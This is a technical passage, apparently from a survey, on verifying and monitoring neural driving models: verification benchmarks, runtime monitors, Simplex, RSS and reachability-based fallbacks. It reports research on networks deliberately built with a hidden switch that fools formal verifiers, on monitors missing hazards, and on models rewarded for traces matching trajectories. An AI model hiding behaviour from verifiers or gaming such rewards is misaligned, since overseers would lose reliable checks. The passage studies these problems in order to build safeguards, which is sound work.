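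The inputs are a second barrier. VGG16 takes in 150,528 numbers per image, while sixteen camera images at the resolution in the *Alpamayo-R1* report contain about 6 million. Each proof for an image classifier also covers only small changes to one chosen image. A change of 1/255 is a single step in brightness, far less than the effect of a passing shadow. Developers could prove such a property for every image in a test set and still have no guarantee about the next image the car's cameras record. Verifying each new image during the drive would not work either. The competition allowed 100 seconds for one small image, while a car that plans ten times a second has a tenth of a second for all its cameras.

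### Defining a pedestrian in pixels

Even with faster verifiers, engineers would still have to specify what to prove. They can do this for the aircraft networks because they can describe a dangerous encounter using distances, angles and speeds. For a camera-based planner, they would like to prove that the planned path avoids any pedestrian ahead. The input set X would then be all images with a pedestrian ahead, and nobody can define that set in terms of pixel values.

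Engineers can write down robustness to small pixel changes as a substitute for correct recognition. This assumes that a person labelled the original image correctly and that the changes are too small to alter what it shows. Most real variation, such as a change in a pedestrian's coat or pose, falls outside these small changes.

One benchmark replaces arbitrary pixel changes with camera movements. It uses a dense three-dimensional scan of a room to calculate how each pixel changes when the camera shifts or turns. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties. These properties are more meaningful, but the shifts are about a hundredth of a millimetre, while a car at 20 m/s moves two metres between planning cycles.

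A more promising approach attaches an image generator to the network. The generator is itself a neural network that turns a few physical quantities into a picture, so engineers can define the input set using those quantities. In one competition benchmark, the inputs are the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The generator draws the scene, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary.

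α,β-CROWN proved eight of these 21 properties, refuted 12 and left one unsolved. A counterexample does not show which network is at fault, since the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance. A proof has a matching limit: it covers only the pictures that the generator can draw, which in this benchmark are at most 64 pixels wide. If the generator never draws a pedestrian carrying a mattress, the proof does not apply to one. Engineers could measure how well the generator covers real scenes, but the overall claim would then depend on a measurement.

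Researchers could also define the property to be verified through concepts inside the network. They can train a probe, a simple formula that uses the network's internal values to estimate whether an image contains, say, a pedestrian. Ataei notes that a certificate for an attention head can bound how far the head's output moves along a probe's direction. A verifier might then prove that small image changes cannot erase the signal for "pedestrian", or that a strong signal always leads to braking. This approach fits a VLM well because a VLM already connects images with words. But the probe learns from examples and can be wrong, and the proof would not cover pedestrians that the probe misses.

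Both approaches leave an assumption unproved, but it concerns a smaller component that developers can test separately. Developers would still need to bound that component's errors before the proof could support a claim about real pedestrians.

### From one output to a whole drive

Closed-loop verification analyses the network together with equations for the car's motion, because a proof about one output does not show that a whole drive is safe. Small errors could add up and carry the car out of its lane even if every planned path satisfied its own limits. The analysis starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's commands for that set, calculates all the states the car could reach one step later, and repeats from those states.

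Loose bounds are especially harmful here because each step starts from the previous step's result. Suppose a lane-keeping network always corrects half of the car's offset from the lane centre. A car that starts within 1 metre of the centre will be within about a millimetre after ten steps. Interval arithmetic bounds the offset between −1 and 1 metre and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5 separately, so its range for the next offset is −1.5 to 1.5. That range grows by half at every step and reaches about 58 metres on either side after ten. A useful tool has to track that a large offset always comes with a large correction.

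An invariant set is a set of safe states from which one step always leads back into the set. If the car starts inside it, a proof about a single step covers a drive of any length. The competition's cersyve benchmark tests this property on control tasks with two to six state variables, using networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. These proofs cover every state in a bounded region, not just small neighbourhoods of test examples.

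Another benchmark concerns the stability of a neural controller for a small four-rotor drone. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of its 80 properties and refuted the rest. The model of the drone's motion is itself a small network trained to approximate the physics, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate. A car has the same problem with tyres and wet roads. (Conventional controllers, whose equations are short and explicit, are easier to analyse in this way.)

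Verifying camera-based control requires both an image generator and a motion model. One benchmark, for an aircraft that taxis by camera, includes the generator but not the motion model. The generator draws the view for a given position and heading, and a network chooses the steering. Combined, they form a network with about 203,000 parameters and four inputs. The task is to prove that the steering always stays within a fixed margin of a simple linear formula, which engineers could then use in place of the network when analysing the aircraft's motion. α,β-CROWN proved this in 59 of 60 cases and found a counterexample in the other.

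This is probably the best existing template for verifying a driving network, but a taxiway is much simpler than a street. A similar proof for a car would need inputs for every nearby road user, limits on how each can move, and a generator that can draw them all. For now, closed-loop proofs suit small controllers that receive a few measured quantities rather than a VLA that receives images.

### Proofs about real numbers and software that rounds

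Most verifiers analyse a network as a function of real numbers, but the computer in the car rounds the result of almost every operation. In exact arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, working from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, while subtracting first gives 1. Graphics processors can change the order of additions from run to run, as earlier sections described.

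Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic can invalidate a safety proof. They built networks with a hidden switch that responds to the precision or order of arithmetic operations. In exact arithmetic the switch stays off, and the verifier correctly proves the network safe. On the target computer, rounding turns the switch on, and the network behaves differently for most inputs. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Calculating the proof more precisely does not help, because the software in the car still rounds.

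They sabotaged their networks deliberately, and an ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a switch by accident. But small differences still matter in ordinary networks, as when the two compiled versions of π0.5 produced conflicting gripper commands. Ladner and colleagues met a milder form of the problem when they checked counterexamples, because an output very close to the limit could pass or fail depending on the software that calculated it. They used one fixed software version and created a separate category for counterexamples that violate the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Tools received points for these, but the organisers did not use them to overrule another tool's proof.

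Leaving a margin helps if engineers can also bound the rounding error. In the two-neuron example, the proof gives 0.3 and the limit is 0.35, so the property still holds if rounding changes the output by less than 0.05. To calculate the rounding error, engineers need to know the order of operations. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the rounded result if the verifier uses an order that produces the most extreme value. When the processor can use many different orders, that order is hard to find. If the software in the car always uses one fixed order, the verifier can use the same one.

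Szász and colleagues also point to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of digits after the point and keeps the rounding error within known limits. Many in-car processors already run networks with 8-bit integers, so fixed-point arithmetic could suit a small safety network. Engineers would have to verify the integer version that runs in the car, because a proof about the original network does not automatically apply to the quantized one.

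## Monitors that check the model while it drives

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system while it runs and raises an alarm if the system violates a stated property. It suits driving models too large to verify because it only has to check the current drive. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) explains that proofs made before deployment typically need a complete and accurate model of the system, while a monitor checks what the system does. Some monitors also predict violations.

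A monitor has to detect a problem using only the signals available in the car, and early enough for the car to act. In the worked example, the model has 0.38 of the 0.58 seconds available for the whole reaction. A monitor that checks finished trajectories has to run after the model, so the two must share those 0.38 seconds. If the monitor takes 0.1 seconds, the model has only 0.28 seconds left, or 0.14 seconds per run.

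### Rules over tracked objects

The simplest monitors apply rules to the objects that the perception software already tracks. Engineers often write these rules in signal temporal logic (STL), which combines comparisons such as "the gap is at least 10 metres" with statements about time. The operator □ means "always", and ◇[a,b] means "at some moment between a and b seconds from now".

Suppose the gap g to the car ahead may fall below 10 metres, as when another car cuts in, but must be back to at least 10 metres within a second. The rule is

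φ = □ ◇[0,1] (g ≥ 10).

STL also gives each rule a robustness value, which measures how far the rule is from being broken. For g ≥ 10 the value is g − 10. The operator ◇ takes the largest value in its time window and □ takes the smallest. Here is the rule on a short trace with a reading every half-second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap g (m) | 14 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
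| g − 10 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Largest value within the next second | 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | – | – |

The smallest number in the last row is −1, so the car broke the rule, missing compliance by one metre. The monitor cannot detect this when the gap first falls below 10 metres. It has to wait another second, until 2.0 seconds, to establish that the gap has not recovered, and a car at 20 m/s travels 20 metres in that second. The stricter rule □(g ≥ 10) would raise the alarm a second earlier, but it would also raise it for every brief, harmless cut-in.

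Sensor readings contain errors, so a measured gap of 10.2 metres may really be 9.8. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *SENTIL*, present a monitoring tool that also handles rules about probabilities, such as

P≥0.99( □[0,10] (d ≥ d_min) ),

which requires the distance d to stay above a minimum for ten seconds with a probability of at least 99%. Engineers first give the tool recordings that pair sensor readings with true values, and it fits a model of the sensor's errors. During the drive, it generates many possible true signals for each reading and calculates the share that satisfy the rule.

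The number of generated signals N limits the precision. To estimate the probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, a standard bound requires

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, that is about 18,400 signals. That error is too large for a rule that permits only 1% failures, and reducing it to a tenth of a point takes 1.8 million. SENTIL also offers sequential tests, which stop as soon as the evidence is clear and usually need fewer signals. None of these methods corrects a wrong error model. If fog makes the sensor noisier than it was in the recordings, the calculated probability will be wrong however many signals the tool generates.

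Many rules depend on the smallest value in a moving time window. SENTIL finds it by keeping a list of readings that could still become the minimum. Each new reading removes all larger ones before it, because it is smaller and will stay in the window longer. The average work per reading is therefore constant, and Quansah and Bonnah proved in the proof-checking language Lean that the result always equals the true minimum. A single reading can still remove up to 850 entries for a ten-second window at 85 readings a second. Engineers can calculate this worst case in advance, which they can't do for the length of a reasoning trace.

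Quansah and Bonnah ran the tool on a Raspberry Pi 4, a $55 computer, in the boot of an autonomous car. The car drove 87 kilometres in two hours while the monitor evaluated 60 formulas 85 times a second.

| Time per cycle | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Mean | 9.57 |
| 99th percentile | 10.71 |
| Slowest of 612,000 | 11.09 |
| Deadline | 11.76 |

The monitor never missed its deadline in two hours, and its timing was far steadier than that of the driving models in earlier sections, with the slowest cycle only 16% above the mean. However, the 0.67 ms margin is a measurement, not a guaranteed bound. Under the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 misses an hour at 95% confidence, even if the cycles are independent.

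The monitor detected 23 rule violations, including three in dense merging traffic where the probability of avoiding a collision fell below its limit. Quansah and Bonnah report no independent count of the hazards on the route, so the drive is evidence about timing but not accuracy. A simulated drive better shows what the probabilistic rules add. At a busy intersection, the car was within its lane limits, so a monitor with only fixed limits would have raised no alarm. The tool calculated only a 94% chance of avoiding a collision over the next ten seconds because the pedestrians' paths were uncertain.

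All of these rules depend on the tracks, so if the perception software misses a pedestrian, the monitor can't detect that the car is too close to that person.

### Estimating safety from images

A monitor can instead estimate the relevant distances from images. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate seven quantities from images, such as the clearance ahead and to each side. They use past-time rules, for example that the clearance was sufficient throughout the last four steps. The monitor can check these rules without a forecast, but it can't warn of future violations.

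The network's estimates can be wrong, so the monitor needs a safety margin. Conformal calibration derives one from the network's past errors:

1. Engineers collect n examples that the network did not train on and for which they know the true values.
2. For each example, they record by how much the network overestimated the clearance.
3. They sort these errors and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted error rate. This error is the margin q.
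4. During the drive, the monitor subtracts q from each estimate and certifies the situation as safe only if the result still satisfies the rule.

With 99 examples and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest error. Suppose q is 1.5 metres. If the network estimates that the car has 4 metres more clearance than it needs, the monitor subtracts q and uses 2.5 metres. If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 and therefore no larger than q. This holds regardless of how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

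One calibration can cover many rules. Signal temporal logic (STL) combines values by taking minimums and maximums, so if every input to a rule is a safe underestimate, the rule's result is also a safe underestimate. Engineers can then change the rule without retraining the network.

Hoxha and colleagues compared two monitor designs. A rolling monitor estimates the current quantities at each step, stores them and combines them over time. A semantic monitor directly estimates the result for the whole time window. The rolling monitor's margin grows faster with the length of the window because it has to cover the worst error at any step. For the clearance ahead, the rolling monitor's margin rose from 0.91 to 2.94 as the window grew from one step to 16, while the semantic monitor's rose from 0.81 to 1.91.

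These figures come from recordings of real traffic published by the robotaxi company Waymo. Each recording lasts 8.8 seconds, with ten steps a second. Hoxha and colleagues used 1,066 recordings for calibration and 567 for testing. The monitor received overhead drawings of each scene, 64 pixels wide, so the test leaves out the difficulty of recognising objects in camera images.

They calibrated for two guarantees at α = 10%. The weaker one is at least a 90% probability that the bound is correct at a randomly chosen moment of a recording. The stronger one is at least a 90% probability that every bound in the recording is correct. The table gives the semantic monitor's results for rules about the last four steps.

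| Rule | Moments that were truly safe | Certified safe, weaker promise | Certified safe, stronger promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance ahead | 100% | 96.9% | 64.1% |
| Clearance ahead, left and right, for a lane change | 100% | 76.8% | 32.6% |
| One quantity from the safety-critical group | 96% | 85.0% | 52.0% |
| All three quantities in that group | 34% | 2.6% | 0.0% |

The bounds were correct at least 90% of the time on every rule, which met the method's guarantee. A 90% guarantee is still weak for a car. Even the stronger version allows an error in one 8.8-second recording out of ten, or up to about 40 such recordings in an hour of driving.

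More calibration data can lower the error rate that the method guarantees, but only slowly, because with n examples the guaranteed rate cannot be below 1/(n + 1). The Waymo calibration set could therefore support a guarantee of about one error in 1,000 recordings at best. At that level, the margin would equal the largest error in the set, and the monitor would certify very little.

The third row of the table shows a more serious problem. Under the weaker promise, the monitor certified as safe 32% of the moments when the rule was broken. Coverage could still be 90% because the rule was broken at only about 4% of moments, too few to affect the average much. Calibrating for the stronger promise removed these false certifications, but the monitor then certified only 52% of all moments as safe.

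### Calibrating for the dangerous cases

A monitor for rare dangers needs a guarantee specific to the dangerous cases. Label-conditional calibration sorts the errors on unsafe examples separately and uses them to set the margin.

Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) used this method to calibrate a VLM as a monitor in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They drew each planned trajectory onto the front camera image and asked the VLM whether the trajectory was safe. A trajectory counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision in the CARLA simulator. Without calibration, Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion parameters, flagged only 4.6% of the unsafe trajectories, and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2, of the same size, flagged only 39.1%.

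Marques and colleagues trained a probe to estimate danger from the VLM's internal values rather than its written answer. They set the alarm threshold separately for safe and unsafe examples, giving more weight to calibration scenes that resembled the current one. They aimed to catch 90% of unsafe trajectories.

| Method | Unsafe flagged, Qwen / Cosmos | Safe flagged by mistake, Qwen / Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
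| VLM's own answer | 4.6% / 39.1% | 0.3% / 1.9% |
| Same threshold for safe and unsafe | 70.9% / 66.7% | 15.4% / 11.9% |
| Separate thresholds, all scenes weighted equally | 77.5% / 80.5% | 27.7% / 30.4% |
| Full method | 89.6% / 88.4% | 51.8% / 44.5% |

The full method nearly reached the target but raised an alarm for about half of the safe trajectories. A car that plans ten times a second would get about five false alarms a second.

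Even separate thresholds guarantee only an average detection rate over all unsafe trajectories. A monitor could catch every trajectory that leads into a wall, miss many that lead into pedestrians, and still catch 90% overall. Marques and colleagues cite a proof that no method can give a useful guarantee for each individual scene from finite data without further assumptions.

### When conditions change

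Conformal calibration requires the new example to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, which means that the order in which they occurred carries no information. A drive in snow does not meet this condition if all the calibration drives were in dry weather. The error in snow is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration errors, so the guaranteed percentage does not apply.

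In CARLA, Marques and colleagues tested on scenarios kept out of the calibration data, although both sets came from the same three families: hard braking, pedestrians on the road and walls. Despite this similarity, the version with separate thresholds and equal weights caught only 77.5% and 80.5% of unsafe trajectories, below the 90% mathematically guaranteed for exchangeable data. The full method relies on a similar assumption, which they say may not hold in their experiments. Its 88% to 90% is therefore a good measurement, but the theoretical guarantee may not apply.

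One remedy is a larger margin. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes the usual condition that the new data stay within a set mathematical distance of the calibration data. One such distance, total variation, is the largest change in any event's probability. If it is at most 5 percentage points, a margin calibrated for 95% still holds at least 90% of the time. If it could reach 10 points, no finite margin can guarantee 90%.

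The remedy works when the assumption is right. In an experiment from *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), the ordinary method missed its 80% target after the data changed, while the version with the larger margin reached it. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies the same correction to rules about where objects are as well as when events happen. But engineers have to choose the permitted distance in advance, and it is hard to see how they could measure it for types of weather or road they have no data on.

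Monitors that recalibrate during the drive have a related limitation. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) points out that a sudden change can make the next prediction almost certain to miss, and that no method can know about the change beforehand. A car needs the monitor most during such a change, for example when it enters a snow squall. To keep the running share of misses within a limit α whatever happens, a method must ensure that a miss at any step would not push the share above α. With α = 10%, a single miss in the first nine predictions exceeds the limit, so those nine predictions must almost always include every possible outcome.

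### Rules defined by example pictures

Some properties, such as being a pedestrian, are hard to define in terms of pixels, distances or speeds. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lets engineers define such properties with reference pictures. An image encoder turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. The basic comparison in a rule checks whether the current image's embedding lies within a threshold distance ε of a reference image's embedding.

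In their example, the reference images show an empty robot gripper, and the rule requires the gripper to stay empty. Over four steps, the distances to the nearest reference image are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The rule fails at the fourth step, when the gripper has grasped the object and the distance exceeds the threshold ε = 0.409.

The choice of ε sets the tradeoff between missed detections and false alarms. In a simulated navigation task, a monitor using the threshold with the best overall balance detected 83% of the moments when the robot reached its goal, with a precision of 87%. A conformal threshold chosen to miss fewer of these moments raised the detection rate to 93% and lowered precision to 79%.

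On recordings of real robot arms, the method scored an average F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.39 for a VLM with 2 billion parameters. (F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are.) The recordings covered only five episodes, and in one of them the monitor got the order of the task's phases wrong because the encoder gave different phases similar numbers. Kapoor and colleagues did not test the method on roads, where the encoder may give similar numbers to a van alone and a van with a pedestrian half hidden behind it.

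### Checking the reasoning against the trajectory

When a driving VLA writes a reasoning trace, a monitor could use the trace as a rule for checking the planned trajectory. If the trace describes a lane change to the left, the monitor can check whether the trajectory includes one. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested this idea on 150 pairs of traces and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5, collected in NVIDIA's simulator.

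They first judged by hand whether each trace was fit to serve as a rule. It had to describe the scene correctly, propose a safe manoeuvre and give reasons that matched the manoeuvre. A third of the traces (50 of 150) failed. Of these, 43 cited something that the images did not support, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. For lane keeping, 61 of 75 traces were reliable, but for lane changes, where a check would be most useful, only 16 of 42 were.

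Of the 100 reliable traces, 26 came with a trajectory that didn't match the trace. To detect these mismatches automatically, Yu and colleagues first converted each trace and trajectory into labels from a fixed list of manoeuvres and compared the labels, which gave an F1 of only 0.38. They then had an AI model judge the trace against the trajectory's coordinates, which gave an F1 of 0.56 to 0.62, depending on the model.

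Many of the judge's errors came from bends in the road. In one case, the trace described a nudge to the left around a trash bin in a lane that curved right. The car did move left within the lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, but because of the curve, its trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of its original heading. Yu and colleagues therefore added each waypoint's distance from the lane centre, taken from a detailed map. This "lane-aware" monitor scored 0.65 to 0.82.

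The table compares it with the fixed labels on the 100 reliable pairs. Nine of the trajectories were unsafe and 91 were safe.

| Monitor and judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unsafe flagged, of 9 | Safe flagged, of 91 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels, no judge | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 2 | 20 | 0.002 s |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
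| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 7 | 18 | not timed |

Disagreement between the trace and the trajectory is a useful warning. Of the 26 trajectories that contradicted their traces, 27% were unsafe, compared with 3% of the others. A simple monitor that checked for road users within two seconds' travel, without using the trace, flagged four of the nine unsafe trajectories and 33 safe ones. Yu and colleagues treat it as a baseline and expect that better monitors of this kind exist.

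But two of the nine unsafe trajectories matched their traces, as did five of 15 in a separate set that Yu and colleagues picked from hazardous scenes. Even a perfect consistency check would miss these, because each trace described a sensible plan that the model carried out dangerously. The 50 pairs with unreliable traces contained another eight unsafe trajectories, almost as many as the 100 reliable pairs. People identified the unreliable traces in the study, but a car would need another monitor to do this.

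All these shares are rough because there were so few unsafe trajectories. One annotator also labelled most of the pairs alone. The test covered only recorded plans, so it does not show that acting on the alarms would have made the car safer.

The trace also may not influence the trajectory at all. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the traces of four driving VLAs, including Alpamayo 1.5, before the models produced their trajectories, for example by replacing "nudge left" with "nudge right". Changing the meaning of the traces moved the trajectories much less than blanking the cameras did. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes similar findings from other audits and notes that guaranteed constraints come mainly from rule-based software outside the model. However, Yu and colleagues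 cite a simulator study, VLADriveBench, which found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning does shape its actions.

A consistency check can work in either case, because it only compares two outputs, the trace and the trajectory. But if the link between them is weak, their agreement is weak evidence of why the model chose the path. Training may weaken that evidence further, because NVIDIA rewards its models for traces that match their trajectories, and a model can earn that reward by accurately describing a bad path.

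### Delays and errors in the monitor itself

A learned monitor can have the same timing problems as the model it checks. The Qwen judge wrote an average of 4,757 tokens per verdict, most of them hidden reasoning, and in the 30.5 seconds a verdict took, the driving model would produce about 305 new plans. Jev, which returns a probability for each possible answer and writes no text, was fast enough to check nearly every plan. But its 95th-percentile time was 0.156 seconds, including communication with a remote server, which would leave the driving model only 0.11 seconds per run in the worked example. Ferrando expects that monitors using language models may need small distilled versions to meet their deadlines, but distillation does not bound their errors. If the monitor and the driving model share a graphics processor, they can also slow each other down.

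The trade-off between misses and false alarms applies to these monitors too. When Yu and colleagues made the lane-aware monitor flag only the clearest contradictions, 77% to 88% of its alarms were correct, but it found only 27% to 42% of the contradictions. At the most sensitive setting, it found at least 92%, but more than half of its alarms were wrong. Requiring two alarms in a row raised the Qwen judge's precision from 0.58 to 0.88, but it cut recall from 0.88 to 0.60 and delayed each alarm by one planning cycle.

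False alarms matter more on the road than in these tests, because real driving contains far fewer dangerous plans. Suppose one plan in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of those while flagging 1% of safe plans. At 36,000 plans an hour, it would raise about 360 false alarms an hour and one correct alarm every three hours. To limit false alarms to one in 100 hours, it would have to flag fewer than one in 3.6 million safe plans. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on whether an alarm slows the car slightly or stops it in the road.

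The monitors' miss rates are just as far from what a safety case would need. The earlier calculation for a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour assumed a monitor that misses one dangerous error in 10,000. Marques and colleagues' monitor misses about one in ten, and the semantic observer missed nearly a quarter of the hazards on video. If a model makes one dangerous error every 10,000 hours and its monitor misses one in ten, the combined failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, a thousand times the target.

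Even that figure holds only if the monitor and the model fail independently. Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 are built on NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason, and Marques and colleagues used Cosmos-Reason2 as one of their two VLM monitors. In a car that combined the two, the model and the monitor might misread the same scenes. A monitor that applied written rules to lidar tracks would have less in common with a camera-based model, but it would cover only the hazards that engineers had anticipated.

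## Fallback controllers and systems that run at two speeds

A monitor's alarm helps only if something else can still bring the car to safety. If a simple fallback controller can always take over in time, the driving model can be late or wrong without causing a crash, and engineers have to prove timing and correctness only for the simpler parts. The main difficulty is ensuring that the takeover never comes too late.

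### The Simplex arrangement

The standard design, called Simplex, pairs an advanced controller that nobody has proved safe with a standby baseline controller simple enough to analyse. The advanced controller normally drives, but a switch chooses between the two in every cycle. Crenshaw (2008) traces the design to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" and describes it as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. The Boeing 777 uses a similar pairing, with a new flight controller backed up by an older one based on the 747's.

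The recoverable region R is the set of states from which the baseline controller can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. Simplex is safe as long as the vehicle is in R at the end of every cycle. The switch lets the advanced controller drive for another cycle only if every state the vehicle could reach in that cycle is in R. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over while it can still recover. A vehicle that starts in R therefore never leaves it, whatever the advanced controller does.

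Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle at distance d. The baseline controller brakes at 6 m/s², with 0.2 seconds set aside for sensing and actuation as before. The car can recover if

d ≥ 0.2·v + v²/12,

which is 37.3 metres at 20 m/s. But the switch has to act earlier, because the model controls the car for another 0.1 seconds after each check. If the model accelerated at 3 m/s² during that time, the car would travel 2.0 metres, reach 20.3 m/s and then need 38.4 metres. The switch must therefore take over if the obstacle is closer than 40.4 metres. If the obstacle comes into view at 45 metres, the model has about 0.23 seconds to start braking before the switch does it instead.

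The car no longer needs a bound on the model's worst-case execution time to be safe. If the model is slow, the baseline controller only takes over more often. The switch and the baseline controller still need such a bound, but a check like this takes a few arithmetic operations and has no loop of unknown length. They must also run where the model cannot delay them, for example on a separate processor.

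Finding R is harder for a real vehicle than in this example. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues use a function B that is above zero in every unsafe state and cannot rise above zero while the baseline controller drives. For a car already braking at 6 m/s², B = v²/12 − d works. As the car slows, v²/12 and d fall at the same rate, so B stays constant. In a collision at any speed above zero, d = 0 and B > 0, so a car that starts braking with B at or below zero cannot hit the obstacle.

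Simplex normally requires engineers to verify the baseline controller in advance. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) removes this requirement with checks at run time. This helps when the fallback is a complicated program, such as a planner that must find a gap on the hard shoulder.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In traffic, the recoverable region also depends on what other drivers might do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is a set of rules for handling this. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot escape a neighbour that swerves into it. Since no car can rule out every accident, their goal is a car that never causes one.

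The rule for following another car assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes at up to b_front. The rear car may be accelerating at up to a throughout its response time ρ, and then brakes at b_rear or harder. With speeds v_r for the rear car and v_f for the front car, the minimum safe gap is

d_min = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_rear) − v_f²/(2·b_front),

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front.

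Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s², b_rear is 6 m/s² and b_front is 8 m/s². The gap must be at least 10 + 0.4 + 38.5 − 25 = 23.9 metres. If the gap becomes shorter, the rear car must make the "proper response", which is to brake at 6 m/s² or harder once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

The proof that the rear car never hits the one in front uses induction, like the argument for Simplex. With several cars nearby, the program calculates a separate acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest, which keeps the computation small. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, treats the rules as a control envelope within which a car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake by any amount its limits allow. RSS can therefore constrain the output of any planner, including a VLA.

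A separate checker also lets the car follow more closely, because ρ becomes the response time of the checker and its fallback rather than the model's. The table keeps the other values from the example.

| Response time | Possible source | Minimum gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | Fast checker and fallback | 17.5 m |
| 0.5 s | Worked example | 23.9 m |
| 1.0 s | Slower planner | 40.6 m |
| 2.1 s | FlashDrive on Jetson Thor, if its average run time were the maximum | 81.3 m |

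The guarantee depends on the assumed braking limits. If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the 23.9-metre gap is 5 metres too short, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 28 km/h. Assuming a larger b_front covers more cases but requires a longer gap. With no limit, the car must leave 48.9 metres, as if the vehicle ahead were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values.

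Regulators cannot set the grip of the road, though. If the rear car can brake at only 4 m/s² while the one in front can still brake at 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 43.2 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that such conditions can make a situation unsafe even when every vehicle follows the RSS rules, and that always assuming the worst grip would produce a car that people are unlikely to want. It proposes dividing the operational design domain into small, strictly bounded regions and proving each one safe. This seems sensible, but the car then has to identify which region it is in, and black ice is hard to detect.

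### Storing a way out

Online reachability analysis calculates the danger for each scene as it occurs, without a separate rule for each type of encounter. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, require that the space the car may occupy never overlap the space other road users may occupy at the same time. They tested the approach on an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

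*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) applies this idea to city traffic by adding a safety layer around an existing planner.

1. The planner proposes an intended trajectory.
2. The safety layer calculates every place that each other road user could reach over time.
3. It takes the first part of the intended trajectory and adds a fail-safe trajectory that ends in a safe state, usually a standstill.
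4. If the combined path never overlaps the other road users' possible positions, the car stores it and starts driving the intended part.
5. If the check fails, the car continues along the last path that passed, including its fail-safe ending.

Step 2 has to assume limits on what people do. A pedestrian who can move at 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 6 metres after three seconds. On a busy street, circles of that size would cover the whole lane and the car could never move. The 2020 paper therefore provides a guarantee of "legal safety", meaning the car causes no accident as long as everyone else behaves in some way that traffic rules allow. The guarantee does not cover a pedestrian who runs into the road against the rules.

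The tests used critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that did not account for other road users, which means the safety layer did not rely on the planner to avoid them.

Storing the fail-safe path also solves much of the timing problem. Suppose the current verified path has half a second of normal driving followed by a stop. The planner and the safety layer have that half-second to produce and verify a replacement. If either is late, the car begins the stored stop. Neither needs a bound on its worst-case execution time for safety, although frequent overruns would make the ride very unpleasant. The controller that steers the car along the stored path still has to run on time.

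### Verifying Autoware's controller

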